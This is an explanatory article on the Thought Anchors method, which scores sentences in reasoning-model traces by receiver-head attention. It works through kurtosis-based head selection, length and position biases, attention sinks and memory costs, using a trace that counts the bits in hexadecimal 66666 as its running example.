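# Finding Pivotal Sentences in Long Reasoning Traces from Attention

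## Reasoning traces and what makes a sentence pivotal

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers. Early examples are OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The written working is called the reasoning trace. Models usually put it between markers that separate it from the answer, and *Beyond the Last Answer* (2025), which studies the answers a model reaches from intermediate points in its working, defines the trace as the text between those markers. A trace for a hard mathematics problem can run to hundreds of sentences. Most are routine sums, restatements of the question or checks of earlier sums. A few seem to set the direction for the rest of the trace, and people who read traces to debug a model or monitor it for unsafe behavior want to know which ones.

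Interpretability is the field that tries to explain a network's output from its internal workings. Its older tools help only partly with reasoning traces because they mostly examine a single forward pass, the computation that produces one token (a word or a piece of a word). A trace takes thousands of passes, and each one depends on all the text so far. The model also draws each token at random from a weighted list of candidates, so the same question can produce a different trace every time. In slides for the later paper *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) compare the trace to the activations inside a forward pass, the intermediate values between input and output. By that analogy, researchers should break the trace into pieces and study how the pieces depend on one another.

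The central study of this kind is *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025). They split traces into sentences and called a sentence a "thought anchor" if it had unusually large influence on the rest of the trace or on the answer. The work came out of MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, with Neel Nanda as main supervisor. The first version was posted on 23 June 2025, and the fourth, dated 27 October 2025, was marked as under review for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Bogdan's page on ML Anthology, a publication index, lists *Thought Branches* as an ICLR 2026 paper but has no entry for *Thought Anchors*.

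### One trace from start to finish

One trace from the study makes a good running example. The problem is to find how many binary digits, or bits, the hexadecimal (base 16) number 66666 has. The answer is 19. Each hexadecimal digit corresponds to four bits, so the obvious answer is five times four, or 20, but the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero does not count.

Bogdan and colleagues print the first 74 sentences, numbered from 0. The model starts with the shortcut and gets 20 bits by sentence 8. In sentence 12 it writes that it should make sure, either by converting the number or by checking whether a leading zero affects the count. Checking for a leading zero would be enough to solve the problem, but the model does not return to it for more than fifty sentences. Instead, it writes in sentence 13, "Alternatively, maybe I can calculate the value of 66666₁₆ in decimal", and adopts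 that idea in sentence 14.

The model then writes the number as a sum of powers of 16 (sentences 15 to 19) and calculates its value, 419,430 (sentences 20 to 33). Sentence 34 gives the number of bits in a number N as the whole-number part of log₂(N), plus 1. Since 419,430 lies between 2¹⁸ = 262,144 and 2¹⁹ = 524,288, its base-2 logarithm lies between 18 and 19, and the model reaches 19 bits in sentence 41.

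The trace now contains two answers, 19 and the earlier 20. In sentences 42 to 45 the model compares them and concludes that there must be a mistake. It repeats the decimal conversion term by term and gets 419,430 again, then rechecks the powers of 2 and gets 19 again. Sentences 64 and 65 return to the conflict, and sentence 66 gives a possible explanation: "Ah, perhaps because leading zeros are not counted."

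The model wavers after that, though the paper treats it as the resolution. It garbles the point about leading zeros in sentence 67, brings back 20 in sentence 68, and asks which answer is correct in sentence 71. In sentence 72 it gives the explanation again, more clearly. The printed transcript stops at sentence 73 because from there on the model reliably reaches 19.

A reader could argue that the pivotal sentence is 13, where the method changes, 42, where the conflict comes up, or 66, where the explanation appears. Bogdan and Macar warn, in an Alignment Forum post adapted from the paper, that picking out important sentences by eye often fails.

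### Why the sentence is the unit

A trace can be divided into tokens, sentences or paragraphs. Tokens are the units the model produces, but there are thousands of them, and a single token such as "6" or "so" rarely amounts to a step in an argument. Bogdan and Macar estimate that there are 10 to 30 times fewer sentences than tokens, and one sentence often states one proposition. Bogdan and colleagues add that sentences often coincide with the steps a language model identifies when asked to divide up a piece of reasoning. Paragraphs tend to combine several steps. A paragraph covering sentences 12 to 19 of the hexadecimal trace would include the doubt about 20, the switch to decimal and the first lines of the sum, and a score for that paragraph couldn't show which of them mattered. The October revision keeps this argument for sentences over tokens.

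A sentence does not always correspond to one reasoning step. Sentence 22 of the example calculates three powers of 16. Sentence 18 is only "So, the number is:" and is incomplete without sentence 19. Sentences 13 and 14 arguably make up one decision, with the idea in 13 and its adoption in 14, so a method that scores them separately has to divide the credit between them.

Some projects use units other than the sentence. *Beyond the Last Answer* divides a trace into "subthoughts" at linguistic cues. *Global CoT Analysis* merges many traces on the same prompt into one graph (CoT stands for chain of thought, an older name for the reasoning trace). It acknowledges that sentences "seem like the natural unit" but uses small chunks of meaning instead. Over six test prompts, its traces averaged 316 tokens and its graphs were reduced to 33 nodes. Bogdan and Macar call the sentence a "reasonable starting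 point", which seems about right.

### Attention heads and attention weights

Reasoning models of this kind are transformers, networks that process text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains multiple attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. When the model processes a token, each head compares it with every earlier token and with itself, then converts the comparisons into attention weights, one per position. The head uses these weights to take a weighted average of the information stored at those positions, and adds the result to what the model computes for the current token.

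The weights are never negative, and for any one token in any one head they sum to 1. If a(t, s) stands for the weight that token t places on token s, then

Σ a(t, s) = 1, summing over all s up to and including t.

Each token's attention weights in a given head sum to 1. Suppose a token in sentence 42, where the model returns to the 20-bit answer, places 0.7 of its weight in some head on the tokens of sentence 8. That leaves 0.3 for the rest of the text. Another head in the same layer may distribute its weights completely differently. The study's main model has 48 layers with 40 heads each, so every token has 1,920 separate sets of weights. Some heads concentrate their weights on a few earlier sentences, and Bogdan and colleagues call these receiver heads.

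Attention weights appeal to researchers partly because the model already computes them whenever it processes a trace, whereas any method that alters the trace has to run the model again. However, a weight shows only where a head drew information from, not whether that information made any difference. A head can put most of its weight on a sentence whose content the later layers do not use. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that attention weights do not necessarily imply causal links. They treat heavy attention as a plausible way for an important sentence to exert its influence, a hypothesis that needs other evidence.

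### Three meanings of "pivotal"

In one sense, a sentence is pivotal if later sentences attend to it heavily. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), a paper on stopping outsiders from training copies of a model on its traces, uses "thought anchor" in this sense. It scores each sentence by the attention it receives, through a small set of heads, from sentences several steps later, and calls the high-scoring sentences anchors. It treats this score separately from the kind of step a sentence performs, such as planning or calculating.

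"Pivotal" can also mean that replacing the sentence changes the final answer. Researchers test this by swapping in a sentence with a different meaning, having the model finish the trace many times, and comparing its answers with those it reaches when the original sentence stays. The LessWrong post *Understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes* explains a sentence's importance this way when it summarizes the original study.

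In the remaining sense, a sentence is pivotal if replacing it changes what the model writes later, whether or not the answer changes. For example, a plan to count the fours in a list of page numbers makes it more likely that a later sentence starts counting fours.

A sentence can have one of these properties without the others, as the hexadecimal trace suggests. Sentence 33 states that the number is 419,430 in decimal. The count of bits depends on that figure, so later sentences may well attend to it strongly. But the sum written out in sentence 19 more or less settles the total, and a model that skipped sentence 33 would probably produce the figure a line later. Sentence 46 announces a check of the calculations and opens a dozen sentences of repeated arithmetic. Without it those sentences might never appear, but the check only confirms the earlier result, so the answer could well be 19 either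 way. Sentence 13, by contrast, could decide the outcome by turning the model toward decimal conversion and still receive little attention, because later steps can work from the written-out sum. These are interpretations of the text, and only measurement can show whether the model behaves this way.

A sentence that changes the answer will nearly always change some of the text leading up to it, but a sentence can easily change the text without changing the answer. Attention has no such logical connection to either effect, so whether it tracks them is an empirical question. A method that finds pivotal sentences from attention weights can only be as good as attention is at tracking these effects.

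### The study's material

The main model is DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its much larger R1. Bogdan and colleagues ran it ten times on each of 1,000 problems from MATH, a standard collection of competition mathematics questions, and chose ten difficult problems that it solved 25 to 75% of the time, or in three to seven of the ten attempts. This range makes sense because if a model always gets a problem right, no sentence can change whether it succeeds.

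For each problem they generated one trace that ended in a correct answer and one that ended in a wrong one, 20 traces in total. They sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which makes the model favor likelier tokens more strongly, and a top-p of 0.95, which drops the least likely candidates from each draw. In the June 2025 text the traces average 144.2 sentences (95% confidence interval 116.7 to 171.8) and 4,208 tokens (3,479 to 4,937), or about 29 tokens a sentence. The analysis leaves out the part of each trace after the model gives the same answer in more than 98% of its continuations. An appendix repeats part of the work on a smaller model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with the same ten questions.

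The sample is small. Its twenty traces contain nearly 2,900 sentences, but sentences in the same trace share a problem and a line of argument, so they are far from independent. The traces cover only ten problems, all from competition mathematics. The sample is probably this small because the method takes so much compute, since 100 continuations from every sentence would come to almost 290,000 model runs. The selected problems are also ones on which the model wavers, where one would expect turning points, so the results don't show how common pivotal sentences are in ordinary use, where a model may find most questions easy.

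The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, one of two statistics that recur in the study, measures how far one probability distribution departs from another: D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)), summed over all outcomes x. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as they separate. In an invented example, suppose the model answers 19 or 20 equally often without a certain sentence, and answers 19 in 90% of runs with it. The divergence of the even split from the 90–10 split is about 0.51 in natural logarithms. In the opposite direction it is about 0.37, so the order of the two distributions matters. KL divergence also ignores which answer is right, so a sentence that leads the model to a wrong answer can score as high as one that corrects it.

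Spearman's correlation, written ρ, compares two rankings. It is 1 when two measures put the sentences in the same order, −1 when one order reverses the other, and near 0 when the orders are unrelated. Because it uses only ranks, it can compare an attention score with a KL divergence even though the two have different scales. Bogdan and colleagues calculate it within each trace and then average over the traces, so long and short traces count equally.

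## Turning attention weights into a score for each sentence

When Bogdan and colleagues pass a finished trace through their main model, each of its 1,920 attention heads produces a grid of weights with a row and a column for every token. They reduce these grids to one number per sentence by finding the receiver heads and averaging the attention that each sentence gets through them.

### From tokens to sentences

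A program first has to split the trace into sentences, which is difficult because traces are full of formulas, colons and numbered lists. *Hiding in Plain Sight*, the paper on protecting traces from copying, ends a sentence at terminal punctuation. In the printed transcript of the hexadecimal trace, line breaks seem to end sentences too. Sentence 18 ends in a colon, sentence 19 is a bare formula and sentence 20 is "Let me compute each term:". If only full stops, question marks and exclamation marks counted, sentences 18 to 21 would merge into one unit, and sentences 23 to 33 would merge into another because most of those lines of arithmetic have no full stop. Sentence 20 is one of the sentences that stand out in this trace, so the splitting rule can affect the result.

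The next step averages the token weights within each pair of sentences. If a(t, s) is again one head's weight from token t to token s, and len(i) is the number of tokens in sentence i, the attention from a later sentence i to an earlier sentence j is

The attention score for sentences i and j is the average attention weight over every pairing of a token t in sentence i with a token s in sentence j: A[i, j] = Σ a(t, s) / (len(i) × len(j)).

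Suppose sentence i has two tokens and sentence j has three. The first token of i places weights of 0.6, 0 and 0 on the tokens of j, and the second places 0.3, 0.3 and 0. The weights add up to 1.2 over six pairs of tokens, so A[i, j] is 1.2 / 6 = 0.2. If sentence j had 30 tokens and received the same total, A[i, j] would be only 0.02. Because A[i, j] is an average over token pairs, a long sentence must receive more total attention than a short one to get the same value.

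Averaging like this assumes that the sentence is a sensible unit for attention as well as for reading. Bogdan and colleagues found some support for this assumption, since tokens in the same sentence received more similar attention than tokens in different sentences, but they did not test it formally.

Each head now has a sentence-by-sentence matrix. Row i shows where sentence i looks, and column j shows which later sentences look back at sentence j. A sentence that many later sentences attend to appears as a vertical stripe in a plot of the matrix, and the vertical attention score measures how strong the stripe is:

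v[j] = the mean of A[i, j] over all sentences i with i ≥ j + 4.

The formula leaves out the nearest sentences because a sentence usually attends to its immediate neighbors whatever they contain. For example, line 24 of the hexadecimal trace continues the arithmetic of line 23, so a researcher would learn very little from strong attention between them. Bogdan and colleagues describe pairs "at least four" sentences apart, but in their appendices they describe ignoring the four nearest sentences, which would make the smallest distance five. The difference should hardly matter in a trace of 144 sentences. Either way, the last few sentences of a trace get no score because no later sentence is far enough away.

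### Kurtosis as a measure of concentration

Each head now has a list of vertical attention scores, one for each sentence that can have one. Some lists are fairly even and others have a few tall spikes. Bogdan and colleagues show head 6 of layer 36 as an example of a spiky one. To put a number on this they use kurtosis, a statistic for how heavy the tails of a distribution are. For n scores with mean m, it is

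κ = [Σ (v[j] − m)⁴ / n] / [Σ (v[j] − m)² / n]².

Raising deviations to the fourth power lets a single score far from the rest dominate the numerator. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. Many programs subtract this 3 and report "excess kurtosis", as the Python library SciPy does by default. Subtracting 3 from every head's value doesn't change the order of the heads or which ones a researcher selects, but it matters when comparing published values from two studies. The values in the toy case below keep the 3.

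Suppose a trace has 14 sentences, of which the first ten have a score. One head gives sentence 6 a score of 0.10 and the other nine 0.01. Shifting or scaling all the scores together doesn't change their kurtosis, so we can replace 0.10 and 0.01 with 1 and 0. The mean is then 0.1, with sentence 6 lying 0.9 above it and the others 0.1 below. The average squared deviation is (0.81 + 9 × 0.01) / 10 = 0.09, the average fourth power of the deviations is (0.6561 + 9 × 0.0001) / 10 = 0.0657, and the kurtosis is 0.0657 / 0.09², or about 8.1.

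Suppose a second head gives five of the ten sentences a high score and the other five a low one, with every score 0.5 from the mean. The average squared deviation is then 0.25 and the average fourth power is 0.0625, so the kurtosis is 1, the lowest possible value.

If k of n sentences each get the same high amount of attention and the rest each get the same low amount, the kurtosis is n² / (k(n − k)) − 3. The table gives values for a toy trace and for one about as long as those in the study.

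| Sentences with a high score | Kurtosis, 10 scored sentences | Kurtosis, 140 scored sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.1 | 138.0 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 68.0 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 44.7 |
| Half of them | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Kurtosis therefore favors heads that concentrate their attention on a single sentence. A head that put equal weight on six pivotal sentences out of 140 and none on the rest would look like a good detector, but its kurtosis would be 21.4, less than a sixth of the value for a head that attends to only one sentence. Real heads don't divide their weight this cleanly, but high kurtosis alone doesn't mean that a head tracks the several turning points a long trace may have.

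### Why long traces can count for more

The one-spike value depends on the number of sentences. With one score of 1 and n − 1 scores of 0, the mean is 1/n. The spike deviates by (n − 1)/n and each of the others by −1/n. The average squared deviation simplifies to

(n − 1) / n²,

and the average fourth power to

(n − 1)(n² − 3n + 3) / n⁴.

Dividing the second by the square of the first gives

κ = (n² − 3n + 3) / (n − 1) = n − 2 + 1/(n − 1).

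For n = 10 the formula gives 8 + 1/9, which rounds to the 8.1 in the toy case. The formula also gives the largest kurtosis that any n numbers can have, so the maximum rises by about one with each sentence added to a trace.

This becomes a problem at the next step, when Bogdan and colleagues average each head's kurtosis over all the traces. For example, nine traces might have 50 scored sentences each and one might have 500. Head X's scores spike at a single sentence in each of the nine short traces, and its kurtosis in the long one is an unremarkable 3, so its average is about 43.5. Head Y has one such spike in the long trace and a kurtosis of 3 in each short one, so its average is about 52.5. Head Y ranks above head X even though it behaved like a receiver head in only one trace out of ten.

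The confidence interval around the study's average trace length of 144 sentences implies a standard deviation of about 59. A trace one standard deviation below the average would have about 85 sentences, and its kurtosis could be at most 79 after dropping the last four. A trace one standard deviation above the average would have about 203 sentences and a maximum kurtosis of 197. Some traces can therefore contribute about two and a half times as much to a head's average as others.

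The length bias in kurtosis appears when a head picks out a fixed number of sentences however long the trace is. If a head instead picks out a roughly constant share, say one in twenty, its kurtosis is about the same at any length, because n cancels out of the formula. *Thought Anchors in Reasoning vs Non-Reasoning Models* (2026), a blog post that applies the method to two smaller models, warns that kurtosis is sensitive to how many sentences the trace has and how the program splits them up. A simple remedy would be to rank the heads within each trace and average the ranks across traces.

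### Choosing the heads and averaging their scores

Once every head has an average kurtosis, Bogdan and colleagues sort the heads and keep the top K as receiver heads. A sentence's receiver-head score is the mean of its vertical attention scores over those heads:

score[j] = (1/K) Σ v_h[j], summing over the K receiver heads h.

A sentence with a high score is a broadcasting sentence. The formula counts every receiver head equally, but heads with larger attention weights overall affect the score more. Kurtosis is used only to select the heads.

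The number of heads, K, varies between analyses. The study uses 16 heads to compare kinds of sentences in the main model, 32 for the hexadecimal trace and 64 to compare attention with resampling. These are 0.8%, 1.7% and 3.3% of the model's heads. For the smaller R1-Distill-Llama-8B, it uses 64 heads to compare kinds of sentences because they showed more pronounced differences than a smaller set. Because this choice was made after seeing the results, the size of those differences deserves some caution, although Bogdan and colleagues report that the same kinds of sentences score highest.

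A percentile cutoff avoids setting a kurtosis threshold by hand. *Thought Anchors in Reasoning vs Non-Reasoning Models* counts a head as a receiver head if its mean kurtosis exceeds the 99th percentile for its model. This gives 12 heads out of 1,152 in Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a reasoning model, and 3 out of 272 in Gemma-3-4B-IT, an ordinary instruction-following model. The post notes that these counts don't show which model has more receiver heads, since the rule picks about 1% of the heads in any model, even one where no head concentrates its attention.

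### Whether the same heads turn up again

Some head will always have the highest kurtosis, so it matters whether the same heads rank highest from one problem to another. Bogdan and colleagues calculated every head's kurtosis on half of the problems and again on the other half. In the June 2025 text, the two sets of values correlate at .67. This understates the reliability of the full set, because each half has only five problems. The usual adjustment, the Spearman–Brown formula 2r / (1 + r), gives about .80 for all ten. Receiver heads therefore seem fairly stable across problems, at least for this model on competition mathematics.

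The same text reports that vertical attention scores correlate at .60 on average between pairs of the 16 heads with the highest kurtosis, compared with .45 between randomly chosen heads. Receiver heads therefore agree more than other heads do on which sentences score highly, but the gap is modest. The .45 baseline is high, so other heads share much of a receiver head's scoring pattern, possibly because features such as a sentence's position affect every head.

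Averaging removes much of the remaining noise. By the general form of the same formula, the mean of 16 heads that correlate at .60 has a reliability of 16 × .60 / (1 + 15 × .60) = .96. Another 16 heads of the same kind would rank the sentences in nearly the same order, so the choice between K = 16 and K = 32 probably matters little. High reliability doesn't mean that the model needs these heads. Bogdan and colleagues tested that separately by disabling heads.

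The location of receiver heads is less settled. In R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, kurtosis tends to rise from early to late layers, and it rises sharply for some heads near the end. Bogdan and colleagues find that the 512 heads with the highest kurtosis make up more than half of the heads in some late layers. Late layers are a plausible place for receiver heads because they are closest to the model's choice of the next token. But R1-Distill-Llama-8B doesn't show this trend. A minority of its heads also have unusually high kurtosis, but they don't become more common toward the end of the network.

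*Understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes* reports a different result for the same Llama model. On legal reasoning, the model's receiver heads cluster in the later layers. The post describes this as consistent with the original findings on mathematics, but it conflicts with the original result for the Llama model and agrees with the one for the Qwen model. The change from mathematics to law may explain the conflict. Qwen3-4B-Thinking adds some support for the late-layer pattern. Its kurtosis rises sharply in the second half of the network over 100 traces on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The three Gemma heads sit mostly in early layers, but three heads are very few to locate a pattern with, and the post did not match the length of the two models' traces. Late-layer concentration therefore looks common in Qwen models, but it is too early to call it a property of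 reasoning models in general.

### The scores on the hexadecimal trace

For the trace about 66666, Bogdan and colleagues average the top 32 heads and plot each sentence's score. Bogdan and Macar name six sentences that receive high attention. The table lists these sentences alongside the parts of the trace that the study identifies.

| Sentence | What it contains | Part of the trace |
|---|---|---|
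| 20 | "Let me compute each term:" | Working out the decimal value (20–33) |
| 34 | The formula for the number of bits | Getting 19 bits from the decimal value (34–41) |
| 42 | A reminder of the earlier answer, 20 | Noticing that the answers conflict (42–45) |
| 46 | "Wait, let me check my calculations again." | Repeating the decimal conversion (46–58) |
| 59 | "That seems correct." | Rechecking the number of bits (59–62) |
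| 64 | The argument for 20 bits, once more | Returning to the conflict, up to the explanation in 66 |

These cuts divide the trace into a sequence of tasks, and reading only the six sentences gives a fair idea of how the model approached the problem. Most of the six contain no result. Sentence 20, for example, announces a calculation that lines 20 to 33 carry out.

Sentence 59 fits less well because it ends the check of the decimal conversion, and the check of the powers of 2 only begins at sentence 61. Bogdan and colleagues describe receiver heads as pointing to sentences that start computations or state key conclusions, which allows for this case. But that description is broad, and a large share of sentences in any trace do one or the other.

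The match between high scores and the boundaries of the parts is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the study defined the parts around the sentences that receive high attention. A better check would be to have people divide the trace without seeing the scores, then compare their boundaries with the peaks. They would probably choose similar boundaries in this trace, since phrases such as "Now, to find out" and "Wait, but earlier" mark the changes of task. If so, the receiver heads are finding structure that a careful reader can also see, but automatically and for any number of traces.

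The six peaks do not include sentence 13, where the model turns to decimal conversion, or sentence 33, which states the value 419,430 that the next steps need. Bogdan and Macar give the six as examples, so other sentences may also score fairly high. Still, sentence 13 has the highest counterfactual importance in the whole trace, and a reader guided by these six peaks would skip it and go to sentence 20, where the model starts to carry out what it decided in 13 and 14.

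The score also doesn't show which later sentences attend to a given sentence. A sentence that gets a little attention from everything after it can have the same score as one that gets a lot from a single later passage. Averaging each column of the sentence-by-sentence matrices removes this information.

### A second version of the routine

*Hiding in Plain Sight* gives the procedure as pseudocode, with a few changes. The procedure runs the model on the prompt and response together and averages the token attention weights for each pair of sentences. Each sentence's score is the average attention it receives from sentences more than four places later, or zero if there are none. The procedure selects the top 32 heads once per model, using 200 traces, and scores every new trace with those heads.

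The main change is to subtract a shared profile from each head's vertical attention scores before computing kurtosis. For each trace, the routine averages these scores across all heads to get the profile, μ[j]. Kurtosis then measures how concentrated the differences v[j] − μ[j] are. The subtraction is meant to remove the baseline that all heads share, which makes random heads correlate at .45 in the Bogdan study.

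In the toy trace, suppose the average head gives sentence 0 a score of 0.10 and each of the other nine 0.01. Head A gives the same scores. Its raw kurtosis is 8.1, but subtracting the average leaves zero for every sentence, so there is no reason to select it. Head B gives 0.10 to both sentence 0 and sentence 6. Its raw kurtosis is only 3.3 because it has two spikes. After the subtraction only the spike at sentence 6 remains, and the kurtosis is 8.1. The original method would rank head A higher, although it only matches the average. The new one ranks head B higher because it gives a high score to a sentence that other heads score low, which seems better for finding pivotal sentences.

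Subtracting the profile has a side effect, because kurtosis treats a deviation below the mean just like one above it. Suppose head C gives all ten sentences 0.01. The subtraction leaves −0.09 at sentence 0 and zero elsewhere, which again has a kurtosis of 8.1. Head C would tie with head B because it gives sentence 0 less attention than the other heads do. The routine calculates the final scores from the raw values, without the subtraction, so a few heads like C would mostly dilute the scores rather than reverse them. A researcher could exclude these heads by also requiring that the largest difference be positive.

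The settings also vary within *Hiding in Plain Sight*. To analyze which kinds of sentences score high, it selects 28 heads using ten traces, then scores 50 other traces on each of two datasets, MATH and the general-knowledge test MMLU. Using separate traces improves on the original study, which selects heads and scores sentences on the same 20 traces. When selecting heads, *Hiding in Plain Sight* reads at most 2,048 tokens of each trace, or roughly 70 sentences at the main study's ratio of 29 tokens per sentence. This limits how much a long trace can dominate the average, but it ignores everything after that point.

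To compare two models, the paper keeps the heads whose kurtosis is above the 95th percentile for their own model. In R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the median head has a kurtosis of 7.5 and the 95th percentile is 23.2. The paper states that this cutoff leaves 24 heads, but the model has 784 heads (28 layers of 28), and 5% of that is about 39. Some other step must have removed the rest, and anyone repeating the analysis would have to guess what it was.

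### What the scores cost

The scores need no extra pass, as Bogdan and colleagues describe, if the program saves the attention weights while generating the trace. Fast generation software usually doesn't, because it calculates each head's weighted average without storing the weights. A researcher would therefore often run the finished trace through the model once, using slower code that returns the weights. *Hiding in Plain Sight* counts one such pass per trace after the heads have been chosen. Resampling the average trace would take about 14,400 model runs.

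Attention weights take a lot of memory to store. At the average trace length of 4,208 tokens, each head has 4,208 × 4,208 weights, or 17.7 million. Across 1,920 heads that makes about 34 billion. About half of them are zero, since a token can't attend to later ones, but ordinary code stores the full matrix. At two bytes a weight the total is 68 gigabytes, more than twice the size of the model itself. Memory use grows with the square of the trace length, so a trace of 10,000 tokens would need 384 gigabytes.

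To limit memory use, the program reduces the weights one layer at a time. Each layer has 40 heads and about 708 million weights, which take up 1.4 gigabytes. The program averages each head's weights into a matrix of about 144 by 144 sentences, saves it, and discards the original weights before moving to the next layer. The averaging takes two matrix multiplications per head, one to pool the rows into sentences and one to pool the columns. The saved matrices for the whole model contain about 40 million numbers, roughly 850 times fewer than the original weights.

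Scoring a new trace takes less memory than selecting the heads, because the program only has to record the receiver heads. With 32 of them, the full token grids contain about 570 million weights, or 1.1 gigabytes, even if the program doesn't reduce them layer by layer. The saving in computing time is smaller, because the model still has to run nearly all of its layers when the receiver heads are in the late ones.

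## What else raises or lowers a sentence's attention score

A sentence's receiver-head score depends partly on its position in the trace, length and punctuation, which can raise or lower the score whether or not the sentence matters. Bogdan and colleagues list position among the limitations of their method, and an appendix to the June 2025 text describes two opposing position effects.

### Dilution and proximity

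Dilution lowers the scores of later sentences because each token's attention weights in a head sum to 1, so later tokens split their attention among more sentences. In the appendix's hypothetical example, a trace has only two broadcasting sentences by sentence 20, and each gets 50% of the attention from sentences 21 to 29. By sentence 100 it has ten, and each gets 10% of the attention from sentences 101 to 109. Sentence 20 also gets only 10% by then, but its average includes the earlier stretch when it split attention with just one other sentence, so it scores higher than sentence 100.

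Proximity raises the scores of sentences near the end of a trace. Sentences attend more to recent text than to distant text, and a late sentence has only nearby sentences after it. In a trace of 120 sentences numbered from 0, sentence 100 receives attention from at most 19 places away, while sentence 20 receives it from up to 99 places away. Many weak, distant links therefore lower the average for sentence 20 but not for sentence 100.

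Bogdan and colleagues see no reason why the two effects should be equal in size, and a toy model supports this view. Suppose a trace has four blocks of equal length, each opening with a broadcasting sentence, and these four sentences are equally important. A receiver head divides its attention among the broadcasting sentences so far in proportion to their weights, and a sentence's weight is multiplied by r for each block further back it lies. If r = 0.5, the weights in the third block are 0.25, 0.5 and 1, which add up to 1.75, so the shares are 0.14, 0.29 and 0.57. A sentence's score is its average share over its own block and all later ones.

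| Factor per block (r) | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Sentence 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no proximity effect) | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.53 |

With no proximity effect, the earliest sentence scores twice as high as the latest. With r = 0.5, the latest scores highest. At r = 0.65, the earliest and latest sentences score the same, but the middle sentences score lower, so the effects cancel only for that pair. The rate of decline may differ between real attention heads.

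The vertical attention score leaves out the nearest sentences, but this changes the average distances little. In the 120-sentence trace, the sentences after sentence 20 are 50 places away on average, and those after sentence 100 are 10 places away. If only sentences at least four places later count, the averages become 51.5 and 11.5, so the average distance is still more than four times as long for sentence 20. The rule also doesn't correct for dilution, and it leaves very few sentences contributing to the last few scores. Sentence 115, for example, gets its whole score from sentence 119.

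Position effects are gradual, though. Sentences 19, 20 and 21 of the hexadecimal trace face almost the same competition and are almost the same distance from the rest of the text, so position can't explain why sentence 20 stands out from its neighbors. But position could well affect whether sentence 20 scores higher than sentence 64, and any method that takes the top few sentences from a whole trace depends on such comparisons.

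It is also hard to separate the effect of proximity from that of context length. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) points out that average attention must fall somewhat with distance for purely arithmetic reasons. A token can attend to something 3,000 tokens back only if at least 3,000 tokens come before it, and in a context that long each earlier token gets a smaller share of attention on average. Isolating proximity would require comparing how much attention the same later sentence gives to near and distant sentences. The decline measured in that study can't be used to correct receiver-head scores, because it is averaged over all layers and heads, which hides the differences between them.

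Bogdan and colleagues considered a correction, such as weighting the attention matrices by position, but decided against it. They write that exploratory analyses gave no evidence that position invalidated any of their findings. The appendix gives no numbers from them, so a reader can't tell how large an effect these analyses could have detected.

### Attention sinks

Attention sinks are tokens that draw heavy attention although they carry little information. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, treats this mismatch as essential to the definition, so a token that gets a lot of attention because later text needs it isn't a sink. One criterion in the survey counts a token as a sink if its total attention exceeds some multiple of the average for all tokens, and that multiple has been set as high as 1,000.

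The best-known attention sink is the first token of the context. According to *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026), Xiao and colleagues documented it in 2023 in models such as LLaMA. In a reasoning model, that token is in the prompt, before the trace, so the attention it receives doesn't directly raise any sentence's score. But it does change how much each later sentence contributes to the scores of earlier ones. If the tokens of one sentence put 90% of their attention on the first token and those of another put 30% there, the second sentence has seven times as much attention left for other tokens. The vertical attention score averages the raw weights, so the second sentence affects the scores more.

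Sinks inside the trace are a more serious problem. *Unveiling and Harnessing Hidden Attention Sinks* (2024) found them at later tokens too, including the full stop, the colon and the line break, mainly in the middle layers. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) looked at 11 model families and found a weaker kind that arises mostly in the middle layers and lasts for a variable number of layers. These sinks may affect the late-layer receiver heads of R1-Distill-Qwen-14B less than the receiver heads of R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which don't cluster in late layers.

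Nearly every sentence ends in one of these tokens. This would matter less if all sentences ended in the same token and it drew the same attention each time, but some end in a colon and some have no final punctuation. Sentence 20 of the hexadecimal trace, "Let me compute each term:", ends in a colon and is one of the six that Bogdan and Macar single out. The colon is probably not the whole explanation, because sentences 15, 18 and 28 also end in colons and are not among the six.

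Attention to punctuation can also be useful. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) notes that punctuation tokens can become local sinks but often gather information from the tokens before them. A head that attends to the full stop of sentence 33 may be retrieving a summary of the whole sentence, including the value 419,430. It may also attend there only because it has no relevant information to retrieve, and the attention weights alone can't distinguish the two cases.

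### Sentence length

Because the score is an average over tokens, a sink at the end of a sentence helps short sentences more than long ones. Suppose the final token of a sentence gets a weight of s from some later token, and each of the other tokens gets c. For a sentence of L tokens the average is

c + (s − c) / L.

With s = 0.05 and c = 0.002, a five-token sentence averages 0.0116, while a 29-token sentence, about the mean length in the study, averages 0.0037. The short sentence scores about three times as high, although the words in both sentences get equal attention.

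Three of the six high-scoring sentences in the hexadecimal trace are very short, with three words in sentence 59, five in sentence 20 and seven in sentence 46. The other three have between 19 and about 30 words, so shortness can't explain their scores, and plenty of short sentences, such as "There's a discrepancy here", aren't among the six. Still, this arithmetic favors short sentences like "That seems correct." Lines of sums may score lower because tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, usually split long numbers into several pieces.

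Summing the weights on a sentence instead of averaging them would create the opposite bias, because a longer sentence has more tokens to collect attention. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* recommends removing non-content tokens from any analysis built on attention weights. That worked well in its translation model, where the type of token determines the sinks. In a reasoning model, the same filter might discard the summaries that punctuation carries. A user could compute the scores with and without punctuation and distrust any sentence whose rank changes a lot.

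### Does the score reflect the model or the text?

All of these effects would appear in any transformer that read the trace. If receiver heads pick out sentences that matter to a reasoning model's own reasoning, we would expect the scores to differ at least somewhat when a different model reads the same text.

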